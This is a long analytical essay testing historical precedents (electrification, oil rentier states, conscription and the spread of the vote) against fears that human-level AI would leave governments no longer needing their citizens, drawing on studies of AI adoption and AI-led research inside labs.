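If a new technology halves costs for those who adopt it and adoption follows a standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, average cost falls fastest, in percentage terms, when adoption reaches about 59%. At 5% adoption, the level American factories had reached in 1899, the yearly gain is about a seventh of that peak. Electric motors would therefore have made little difference to national productivity in the 19th century even if each had delivered its full benefit from the first day.

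David used the comparison to argue that around 1990 it was too soon to be disappointed in computers. He also warned against using the comparison to predict how fast computers would spread, because that depended on decisions companies and governments had yet to make.

### From invention to everyday use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply David's case to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative. They argue that inventing a technology, building useful products with it and getting people to use them happen at different speeds. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates this with law firms. One company trains a better language model, another uses it to build a legal research tool, and then law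 firms have to be persuaded to adopt it.

Invention can be very fast. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people and developers could expand their tests only gradually.

Adoption is slower still where errors have serious consequences. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 systems that predict people's behaviour to make decisions about them, in areas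 such as criminal justice and child protection. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old.

Outside such areas, they say, people still need time to change their habits, and organisations need longer. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology keeps improving rapidly. They were replying to the many readers who took their essay as a forecast that AI progress would stall. They argue that most of the obstacles lie outside the technology. American air traffic controllers, for example, still work with mid-20th-century equipment, although everyone knows how costly that is. They also distinguish making a tool available from getting people to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT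 first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

According to a footnote in the guide, the thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Narayanan's position on this has shifted somewhat. In remarks quoted by O'Reilly in 2025, Narayanan did not expect self-improvement to be an exception to the usual pattern. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) calls the framework correct "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the continuity with the past. Narayanan still thinks that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

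### Whether AI could do the reorganising

People did almost all of the work that made electrification slow. Engineers redesigned the factories, managers experimented and workers learned new routines. The electricity precedent therefore depends on human labour, as the history of automation does, but in a different way. People kept their jobs through automation because machines could not do everything, whereas in electrification people were the slow part of the process and so delayed the use of the machines.

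Human-level AI could redesign the firm that adopted it, which an electric motor could not do. It could study how the firm works, plan a better arrangement, write the software and run the new process, and copies of it could then do the same for the firm's competitors. Few employees would need to learn anything. If AI could also found companies, as Byrnes suggests, those companies would have no old habits to change. This difference between AI and electricity is relevant, so pointing it out is not special pleading.

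Narayanan and Kapoor reply that much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so AI would have to learn it on the job, separately in each industry and sometimes in each firm. That would slow the spread of current systems. It is a weaker obstacle to human-level AI, which by definition could learn what a new employee learns and might pass it on to its copies.

Their better reply is that some delays have little to do with how fast anyone thinks. Researchers testing a drug must wait to see what it does to patients. Courts have to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, and builders have to put up power stations. Some economic and social knowledge comes only from experiments on people, and societies limit how quickly anyone may run them.

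How much time AI could save depends heavily on these delays. Suppose a changeover takes 40 years, with 30 years of learning and reorganising followed by ten of construction, testing and legal change. If AI does the first part 100 times faster, the total falls to 10.3 years, and even faster AI would hardly reduce it further. If the split is instead 39 years and one year, the total falls to about 17 months. David's history does not give the split for electricity, let alone for AI. The precedent therefore applies in part. Human-level AI would still take time to spread, but nothing in the electrification record shows that it would take decades.

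The outside limits can change too. Robots could speed up construction, and a government that fears falling behind its rivals can relax its safety rules. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competing companies have often cut corners on safety, but they think regulation usually stops this. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo pulled ahead while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence. However, their analysis explicitly leaves out military AI. That is a large gap for anyone worried about the dependence premise, since military service is one of the main things states have needed from their citizens.

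Relying on law and liability to slow the spread of AI also risks circularity, because they slow it only while courts and legislatures enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions would keep serving people who were no longer needed, so anyone who relies on them has to answer that doubt first.

### How much AI companies still needed people in late 2026

If AI can do the reorganising, the first signs should appear at the companies that build it. Their employees know the technology best, their main product is software, and few regulations govern how they write it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) gives a higher figure for the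 autumn, taken from a securities filing. Both figures count only code, so they leave out the work of deciding what to build and checking its quality.

In September, Anthropic published a broader measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, estimating that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Chinese news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much of each kind of work AI was doing, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the work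 was fully autonomous.

One weakness of this measure is that Anthropic used its own product to do the grading. Another is that a research project is more than a list of tasks. In a note responding to the figures, Narayanan predicted that AI would take over whatever people can specify as a task and leave them the essential but hard-to-define work in between. Software development offers some support. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers, and by Narayanan's account they release software only moderately faster.

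It is harder to tell whether AI is speeding up research as a whole. In a report that Anthropic commissioned, METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much on benchmarks in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration, or nearly ten months of extra progress, to help from AI. But it called the estimate very uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

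In October, Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work, finding no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's unusually high score to extra computing power and organisational investment. Such an index could fail to show AI's contribution if each improvement was also becoming harder to achieve.

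In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, as The News International reported. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the two statements are compatible if AI began to make a real difference only with the latest models.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The test covers one small research group outside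 the big laboratories, with demanding standards, so it is weak evidence about most other jobs.

These results show that even the companies furthest ahead still need people, mainly to choose what to work on and judge the results. They also show how quickly AI can spread where errors do little damage and outside limits are weak. Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading a quarter of it in six months, while American factories took about 40 years to electrify half their machinery.

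### What has changed since the 2025 essay

Some of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 is now out of date. They said AI's effect on real software engineering seemed modest, which is no longer true of companies where AI writes most of the code, though the benefit to users remains unclear. They also said AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, which is harder to defend after a year in which AI took over part of the research.

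They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In September 2026, AFP reported, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. The prediction has so far held for teams, but only narrowly. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), Ben Wilson reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

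The figures for AI use in 2024 are too old to show how fast AI is spreading now, and newer ones appear to conflict. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* put the share of Americans using AI at work at 11% in late 2025, slightly lower than before. Both can be true if existing customers were using far more AI while few new ones joined. That would resemble early electrification, when some factories had changed completely but most had barely started.

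### What a slow spread would change

The pace of adoption affects how many workers lose their jobs. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age. If AI takes over that occupation steadily across 40 years, retirements can account for all the lost jobs, provided young people train for something else. If it takes ten years, only a quarter of the workers will have retired, and the rest will lose their jobs.

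Slow adoption would also give citizens time to secure their position. If the dependence premise is right, the early years matter most, because people can demand lasting legal protections or a share of AI ownership while strikes are still disruptive. But governments are slow too, so a country can adopt AI slowly and still fail to prepare for it. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves blame "sclerosis in the federal government" for the lack of investment in protecting society against AI risks.

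Slow adoption offers much less protection against deliberate misuse. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts that AI will change the job market slowly but worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Replying in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They rely on stronger defences to limit that danger.

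A slow start is also no evidence of where the process will end. Electric motors spread slowly but eventually replaced steam engines. Gradual disempowerment is slow by definition, and a state that took 50 years to stop needing its citizens' work would have no more reason to listen to them at the end than one that took five. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, and they say they do not know what comes after that.

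## Oil states that do not depend on taxing their citizens

Some governments already raise most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. Researchers who warn about AI set aside the history of automation because it depended on human labour, but they often cite oil states as a precedent for what happens when rulers need people less.

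A rent here means income well above the cost of producing something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, applying it to states that receive large rents from abroad. According to *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001), Hazem Beblawi later added that the state must receive the money directly and that only a few people may be involved in producing it. States that export coffee don't qualify, because coffee takes many workers to grow and most of the buyers' money goes to private farmers and traders.

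### How oil income frees a ruler

The theory begins with the claim that a government that can live on oil taxes its people lightly or not at all, and that people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in how the government spends its money. They also have less tax to withhold. This claim is modeled on early modern England and France, where rulers who wanted more tax had to bargain with the people who paid it. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe how writers on the Middle East, among them Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, reversed the old slogan into "no representation without taxation".

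Oil money also helps a ruler deal with any remaining discontent. The ruler can buy loyalty with public jobs, subsidies and contracts, which gives businesspeople and civic groups less reason to organise independently. If that fails, the ruler can pay for force. The Republic of Congo used an oil boom in the 1990s to build up its army and train a special presidential guard.

Suppose a crackdown provokes strikes that cut people's taxable income by a quarter. A government that gets 80% of its revenue from taxing that income loses 20% of its revenue, while one that gets 10% loses 2.5%, which it can probably ignore.

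Specialists disagree about whether taxation has this effect. Jill Crystal found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their traditional merchant class. Laurie Brand found that Jordanians pressed harder for representation after foreign aid and money sent home by migrants fell in the 1980s. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand accountability. Heavy taxes provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but not pressure for democracy.

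Oil money doesn't guarantee a ruler's safety. The Shah of Iran had plenty of it and still fell in 1979. Theda Skocpol pointed out that he relied on oil and had not ruled in alliance with any independent social class.

### From oil revenue to AI revenue

Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that governments become more independent of their citizens as they need them less. Most governments now rely on taxes that depend on a productive population, which gives them a reason to support education and innovation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would lose much of that reason, as oil states have. Kulveit and colleagues also see a danger in taxing AI to pay everyone an income. This might keep people out of poverty, but they would then depend for money on a state that no longer needed them.

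Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based an argument on this comparison in 2025 and called it the intelligence curse. They think powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money and can threaten the organisation's hold on power. States build schools, roads and reliable courts partly because these make citizens more productive and so raise revenue. Technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because they compete for scarce engineers. Once AI does the work more cheaply, these investments no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine expect the result to be worse than in oil states, which still need people to run their armies and ministries and have to prepare for the oil running out.

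The precedent of oil states suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A rising share from AI companies would indicate that a state needed its workers less. But Norway treats its people very well, so the share alone is a poor guide to what a government will do.

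Governments may have little choice about relying on AI revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

maximum revenue = S / (1 + e × S),

where S is the labour share and e measures how strongly people cut back their taxable work when taxes rise. If e is 1 and labour receives 60% of income, the maximum is 37.5%. If the labour share falls to 10%, the maximum is about 9%, far less than rich countries' governments now spend. A state in that position would have to tax something else or give up most of what it does.

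### Whether oil hinders democracy

For decades, most of the evidence came from case studies of the Middle East. Nearly every oil state there had been authoritarian since independence, so researchers had little to compare. Ross widened the comparison to 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether fuel exports, as a share of the economy, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and OECD membership.

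Ross found that oil predicted less democracy. A country as reliant on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria had a democracy score about 1.5 points lower as a result. The effect was greater in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with no previous oil, a new field exporting $10 billion a year lowered the predicted score by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other farm products did not lower the score, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and yields little rent.

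The evidence for the mechanism was weaker. If oil works through low taxes, its apparent effect should shrink when the analysis accounts for taxes. It shrank by 17%. Tested separately, government spending accounted for about 7% of the effect and military budgets for about 6%. These tests, which Ross called crude, left most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded within two or three years. These results are a problem for the comparison with AI, which relies more on the tax mechanism than on the overall correlation.

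A footnote in the same article points to a larger difficulty. Oil countries differ from others in history and culture, and researchers who compare them statistically can mistake those differences for the effect of oil. They can reduce this risk by using fixed effects, which in practice means comparing each country with itself over time. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

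Haber and Menaldo (2011) based their challenge on this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*. Using records going back to 1800, they tracked 53 resource-reliant countries over time. According to Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, Haber and Menaldo found the pattern a resource curse would produce in only eight of these countries. In 19 others, more resource wealth went with more democracy, and the remaining 26 had no clear pattern. Haber and Menaldo also found no curse when they analyzed 163 countries.

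Andersen and Ross reanalysed the data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had compared oil countries with their own past but not with other countries in the same years. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more. Andersen and Ross also objected to treating two centuries as a single period. Until the late 1960s, a few foreign companies kept most of the rents from oil produced outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced through better contracts, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

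The timing supports this explanation. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, dictatorships without significant oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Andersen and Ross found a similar break when they used fixed effects, but the size of the effect depends heavily on when they assume the break happened. They estimate that a rise in oil income of about $2,600 a person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. They concede that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause.

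Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil has a negative effect on democracy. Most later studies support a narrower claim than the one Ross began with, namely that oil keeps dictatorships in power. Researchers disagree about whether it also weakens democracies, and some find that it makes them more stable.

Smith and Waldner doubt that the curse is general even among dictatorships. Latin American oil producers have become democratic since the early 1980s, while those in Africa and Southeast Asia have had mixed records. They think that any curse is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that these distort the data. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, they explain how this can happen when the supposed cause also affects which countries survive. If oil helped tiny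 monarchies such as Qatar to remain independent, similar monarchies without oil may have been absorbed by larger neighbours and so be missing from the data. Oil would then appear to cause monarchy when it had only helped these monarchies survive.

The effect of oil also depends on the institutions a country had before finding it. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found evidence of a resource curse when they did not account for those institutions.

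### Norway and Oman

When Norway discovered oil in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and a press that scrutinised the government. It put its oil revenue into a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion by early 2025, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian. Under a rule that the main parties accept, the government normally withdraws only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. It has continued to tax wages and purchases heavily.

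Oman was very poor and had few public services when Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970. His government spent oil money on health care and schools, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to nine in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, but a small group around the president kept it. Infant deaths there fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000 over the same period. Omanis became much healthier and richer without gaining much power. They elect a consultative assembly, but it cannot remove the sultan.

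The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference between the two dictatorships to what their rulers feared. They expect the rulers of oil states to keep most of the money unless sharing it helps them stay in power. Qaboos inherited a war against rebels in the southern province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to win people over.

Norway and Oman both kept the kind of government they had before oil, which supports the view that earlier institutions matter. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effects of a state not depending on its citizens for revenue, because Norway never stopped needing revenue from its citizens. Fuel exports equaled 13% of Norway's economy in 1995, compared with 38% of Oman's, and about 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue still comes from sources other than oil and gas. Norway shows that a strong democracy can manage a windfall,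 but no established democracy has yet had to rely almost entirely on one.

Guyana, which began producing oil in 2019, may eventually provide better evidence. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* finds that the country's large oil discovery has not fundamentally changed its politics, though a few years is a short time to judge by.

### The same test for an alarming precedent

Rentier-state theory explains how a ruler gains independence from taxpayers. None of its steps requires citizens' labour to be valuable, so the mechanism would still operate in a world with human-level AI. Displaced workers found new jobs because machines could not do everything, so that precedent fails once machines can. Oil rulers could neglect their citizens because they did not need to tax them, and AI would extend that condition to more countries. A researcher can therefore reject the first precedent and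 keep the second without appealing to novelty, which answers, at least in principle, the charge of using precedents selectively.

How far the precedent applies to AI is less clear. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and often foreign workers, so they still partly depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues can therefore cite them and still say that nobody has seen a society without this dependence. But they are extrapolating from partial to complete independence, and researchers still dispute the effects of partial independence.

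The Gulf's foreign workers also complicate the dependence premise. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do almost all the private-sector work. They cannot vote, and most can stay only while they have a job. Citizens, whose work these economies need much less, receive secure government jobs and generous benefits. If being needed were enough to gain influence, the migrants would have more of it than the citizens. They have little because employers can easily replace them with other migrants, and human-level AI would make almost everyone that easy to replace. But the citizens' comfortable lives suggest that legal status and a ruler's wish for support can sometimes secure the benefits that people elsewhere gain through their labour.

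Drago and Laine's selective use of individual cases is a more serious problem. They discount Oman's welfare state because a ruler could later withdraw it, and because AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right about surveillance and drones, Oman's generosity would not carry over, since it depended on the threat of revolt. But that is a separate prediction about weapons and who will control them, and the history of oil states does not support it. Without that prediction, Oman is as good a guide as Equatorial Guinea.

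AI income also differs from oil income in ways that weaken the comparison. Oil lies in the ground, so whoever controls the territory can usually control the money. AI income goes to companies, which can report their profits in a low-tax country or run their models elsewhere. Andersen and Ross found no strong sign of a curse while foreign companies kept the oil rents. By analogy, a government that failed to tax AI would not become a rentier state, because it would lack the money to buy loyalty or build up its police. Its citizens might be no better off, since the wealth would belong to companies they have even less power to influence. Rentier-state theory is of little use in that situation and fits better where a government can reliably tax the AI companies based on its territory, or owns them.

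Most of the evidence from oil states is about dictatorships that last longer because of oil, so it supports the fear that AI revenue could help an authoritarian government such as China's stay in power. It gives much less support to a forecast that AI revenue would end democracy in the United States or western Europe.

### Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds

Irwin and colleagues use the comparison with rentier states to argue for research on a token tax. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and companies bill for. A 10% tax would raise ten cents for the government on each dollar a customer spends on using a model. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so a company could not avoid it by moving its data centres.

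Companies could still under-report how many tokens they sell. Irwin and colleagues propose that the firms providing the computing power check the numbers, and they borrow a fallback from Norway's oil taxes. An oil company can hide profits by selling cheaply to its own subsidiary, so Norway taxes such sales at an official "norm" price. Similarly, if the auditors could not verify an AI company's figures, the company would pay a rate based on average use of that type of model. Businesses that run AI models on their own machines would be harder to tax. Powerful countries might also retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs over European digital services taxes.

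Irwin and colleagues describe the precedent carelessly, writing that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Oman. Their tax would also do more to replace lost revenue than to preserve people's influence, because a state funded by token taxes would be a kind of rentier state. It might help that the tax would apply only to AI services bought by final consumers, since the government would then have a reason to want people to have money to spend. But if the government supplied most of that money, it would largely be taxing its own payments.

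Alaska comes closer than Norway to being a democracy that has stopped taxing its citizens' work. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a Permanent Fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend. Alaskans still vote in competitive elections, and the dividend is very popular. However, Alaska is part of the United States, which guarantees those elections and taxes Alaskans' wages, so its experience is limited evidence about an independent state.

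The dividend has also proved easier to cut than many Alaskans expected. The constitution protects the fund's principal, but the yearly payment depends on politicians. After oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, leaving each resident with $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. Norway's fund gives individuals no personal claim, since the money reaches them through the government's budget. Shares in AI companies that people owned outright would be harder to take away than a yearly payment, but the owners would still need a government willing to enforce their ownership.

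## Mass armies, the threat of revolt and the spread of the vote

Oil states show how a ruler may behave with little need to tax citizens. The dependence premise also includes the claim that states gave ordinary people rights because they needed those people to fight, pay taxes and work. Kulveit and colleagues take this claim partly from the sociologist Charles Tilly, whose 1990 book *Coercion, Capital, and European States* explained how European governments grew out of centuries of preparing for war.

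According to Tilly, rulers at war needed men, food and money that people did not want to give up. Taking everything by force was slow and provoked revolts, so rulers bargained, offering courts that protected property and assemblies that approved taxes. Many rulers hired foreign mercenaries until revolutionary France began drafting its own citizens on a huge scale in 1793 and its rivals followed. Mass conscription meant that governments had to bargain with far more of their population.

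Tilly thought that war produced rights only in some cases. Dutch rulers depended on rich merchants and had to bargain with them. Russian rulers had fewer merchants to borrow from, so they gave landlords power over the peasants in return for taxes and recruits. Russian conscripts served for life for most of the 18th century, and serfdom lasted until 1861. The tsars needed peasants for work, taxes and war, as the dependence premise requires, but the peasants had little power to refuse. Rulers' dependence on people helped those people only where they could withhold something or make serious trouble.

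David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, puts more weight on competition between states. In an August 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Duvenaud argued that schooling people and giving them a say in government made a country stronger in war and more productive. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud said. Governments also had to allow people some freedom of movement so they could get to work. Duvenaud expects AI to reverse this pressure. If 30% or 40% of people had no job and could spend all day blocking roads, a government that let them might collapse.

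Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made a related argument in the 2021 essay "Is Democracy a Fad?". Few large states before the 19th century were democracies, and democracy then spread at roughly the same time as industry. If industrial conditions explain that spread, democracy could decline when those conditions end, and automation could end them by making workers less valuable and protest easier to suppress. But the timing also fits other explanations, as it does for the growth of welfare states.

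### What the schools were for

Kulveit and colleagues also say that states provided universal education because they depended on their citizens for an educated workforce and a motivated army, and they cite a 2022 article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. But in that article, "Education or Indoctrination?", Paglayan concludes that frightened elites wanted schools to teach the children of the poor to obey. Paglayan compared primary school enrolment before and after civil wars in Europe and Latin America, using records going back to the early 19th century, and found that undemocratic governments expanded schooling considerably after these wars. Chile's government did so after the civil war of 1859.

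In an earlier article, Paglayan found that in many countries most children already attended primary school before democracy arrived. This counts against the view that states built schools because voters demanded them.

Paglayan's work therefore supports Kulveit and colleagues only in part. These governments depended on ordinary people, but mainly for their obedience. The schools are poor evidence that people receive benefits because their skills are valuable. Even with human-level AI, a government that feared rebellion would have the same reason to run such schools, whatever its pupils' future work was worth, unless it had a cheaper way to prevent rebellion.

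### The vote as a credible promise

Rebellion is also central to the best-known economic theory of why elites shared power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich people who controlled the government gave poorer people the vote to prevent a revolution, even though the new voters were likely to tax them.

In their model, a small elite sets taxes, and the poor majority can overthrow it and take over the economy. The fighting destroys part of the economy, so the majority gains only if what is left is worth more than what it already has. A revolt therefore pays if

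E > D,

where E is the elite's share of income and D is the share of income that a revolt would destroy. Suppose total income is 100 a year and E is 0.6, so the majority has 40. If D is 0.3, a revolt would leave 70, and the majority would gain 30.

Suppose the elite tries to buy peace by transferring 35 a year, the most it can, which would bring the majority's income to 75. That is better than the 70 from a revolt, but only if the payments continue. People can organise a revolt only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, and once the danger has passed the elite has no reason to keep paying. If the threat arises in one year out of ten, the majority can expect an average of only 43.5 a year (one year at 75 for every nine at 40), so it would do better to revolt.

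Nobody believes the elite's promise. Giving people the vote solves this problem, because they can then set the taxes themselves and receive 75 every year. The elite loses 35 a year but avoids losing everything.

If the threat of revolt in the model were present in nine years out of ten, the majority would average 71.5 a year without the vote, slightly more than it would get from a revolt. The elite could then keep power by paying the majority instead of extending the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state long before full democracy, while Britain and France extended the vote despite weaker labour movements. By the same logic, the permanent protesters Duvenaud imagines might win a permanent income but no political power.

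### Automated soldiers and police

In this model, the majority gets the vote because it can revolt, whether or not its work is valuable. Automating soldiers and police therefore matters more than automating other work. The table applies the condition E > D to four cases, again with a total income of 100.

| Elite's share of income | Share a revolt would destroy | Majority's income without a revolt | Majority's income after a revolt | Does a revolt pay? |
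|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 40 | 70 | Yes |
| 60% | 90% | 40 | 10 | No |
| 95% | 30% | 5 | 70 | Yes |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 10 | Yes |

In the second case, the elite has automated forces that would fight until nine-tenths of the economy was gone. A revolt is no longer worthwhile, so the elite has no reason to concede anything. In the third, AI does most of the work but soldiers and police are still human. People then have more to gain from a revolt than before, so in this model automated work alone would increase the pressure on the elite to share power.

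The last case looks hopeful only because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. If one revolt in five succeeded and the others left people with nothing, the majority would get 2 on average from revolting, less than the 5 it already had. Automated forces could easily make the odds that bad or worse.

The model also leaves out strikes, which can threaten an elite without defeating its army. Swedish reforms in 1909 and 1918 followed strikes or workers' protests. By automating work, human-level AI would make strikes far less effective even if every soldier were human, so it would weaken the majority more than the table suggests.

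An elite can also plan ahead and pay for repression. Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, consider an elite that can hire an army to stop every revolt. The elite will do so if the army costs less than democracy, which would cost it 35 a year in the example. They mention El Salvador in 1932 and Indonesia in 1965 as cases of repression. AI could make repression more attractive, since machines might cost less than soldiers and a richer elite would have more to lose from taxation.

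Kulveit and colleagues add that human forces restrain a government in ways that machines might not. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government risks losing their support if it badly mistreats the people they come from. Some German army units were in revolt when the country's old elite accepted democracy in 1918 and 1919. Automated forces would have no family ties to the people they were used against. But somebody has to command them, and that person could turn them against the rest of the elite. Wealthy people who feared this might prefer to keep human soldiers or divide control of the machines.

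### The riots before the Reform Act of 1832

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is the best-studied test of whether fear of revolution spread the vote. The prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords in November 1830 that the purpose of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But politicians may exaggerate a danger to persuade reluctant colleagues, so researchers have looked for evidence in how people voted.

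In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Franck studied the Swing riots, an uprising of English farm labourers that began in August 1830. Most of the riots took place between two general elections, and the second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots happened within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies, then compared constituencies with similar political histories but different numbers of riots nearby.

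Each additional riot nearby went with a rise of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by the Whigs, the main party in favour of reform, and their Radical allies. On this estimate, the riots alone would have raised that share from 42.9% to 48.1%. It actually reached 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the riots account for about half of the gain, though on their figures it is closer to two-fifths. They also found that the riots did not "predict" the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of them, so the places that later had riots were probably not already moving towards the Whigs.

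Something else could still have caused both the riots and the votes. The riots began near Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, and spread along the roads, so Aidt and Franck used the number of days it would take to walk from Sevenoaks to each constituency to predict the number of riots there. Estimates from this method and from matching similar constituencies were two to five times as large as the first one, enough to explain all of the Whigs' gain.

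Saiegh (2024) reanalysed the data in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization* and disputes this. Saiegh argues that the larger estimates based on distance came from ignoring that the riots' effect varied by place and was not linear, and concludes that the evidence does not show that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill or that fear of revolution was the reason people voted Whig.

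Aidt and Franck themselves found a smaller role for fear when they studied Parliament. In March 1831 the House of Commons passed the bill's second reading by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* compares members' votes with events in their constituencies. Petitions and peaceful public meetings had more influence than violence. Unrest in towns had some effect and rural riots had none, and some members supported reform because they expected to benefit from it. Most members did not live in their constituencies, which may be why nearby rural riots affected voters but not them.

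The Act also fits the theory awkwardly. It roughly doubled the electorate, but only to 4–6% of the English population, and the farm labourers who had rioted did not get the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves note that, in their model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority has no value as a promise. The 1867 reform fits better, because it came a year after riots in London's Hyde Park and made working-class voters the majority in urban constituencies.

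*The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, by Aidt, Leon and colleagues, reports a pattern similar to Britain's elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. The evidence supports the view that unrest helped to spread the vote, but it does not show that unrest would have been enough without peaceful campaigning and politicians who saw some advantage in reform.

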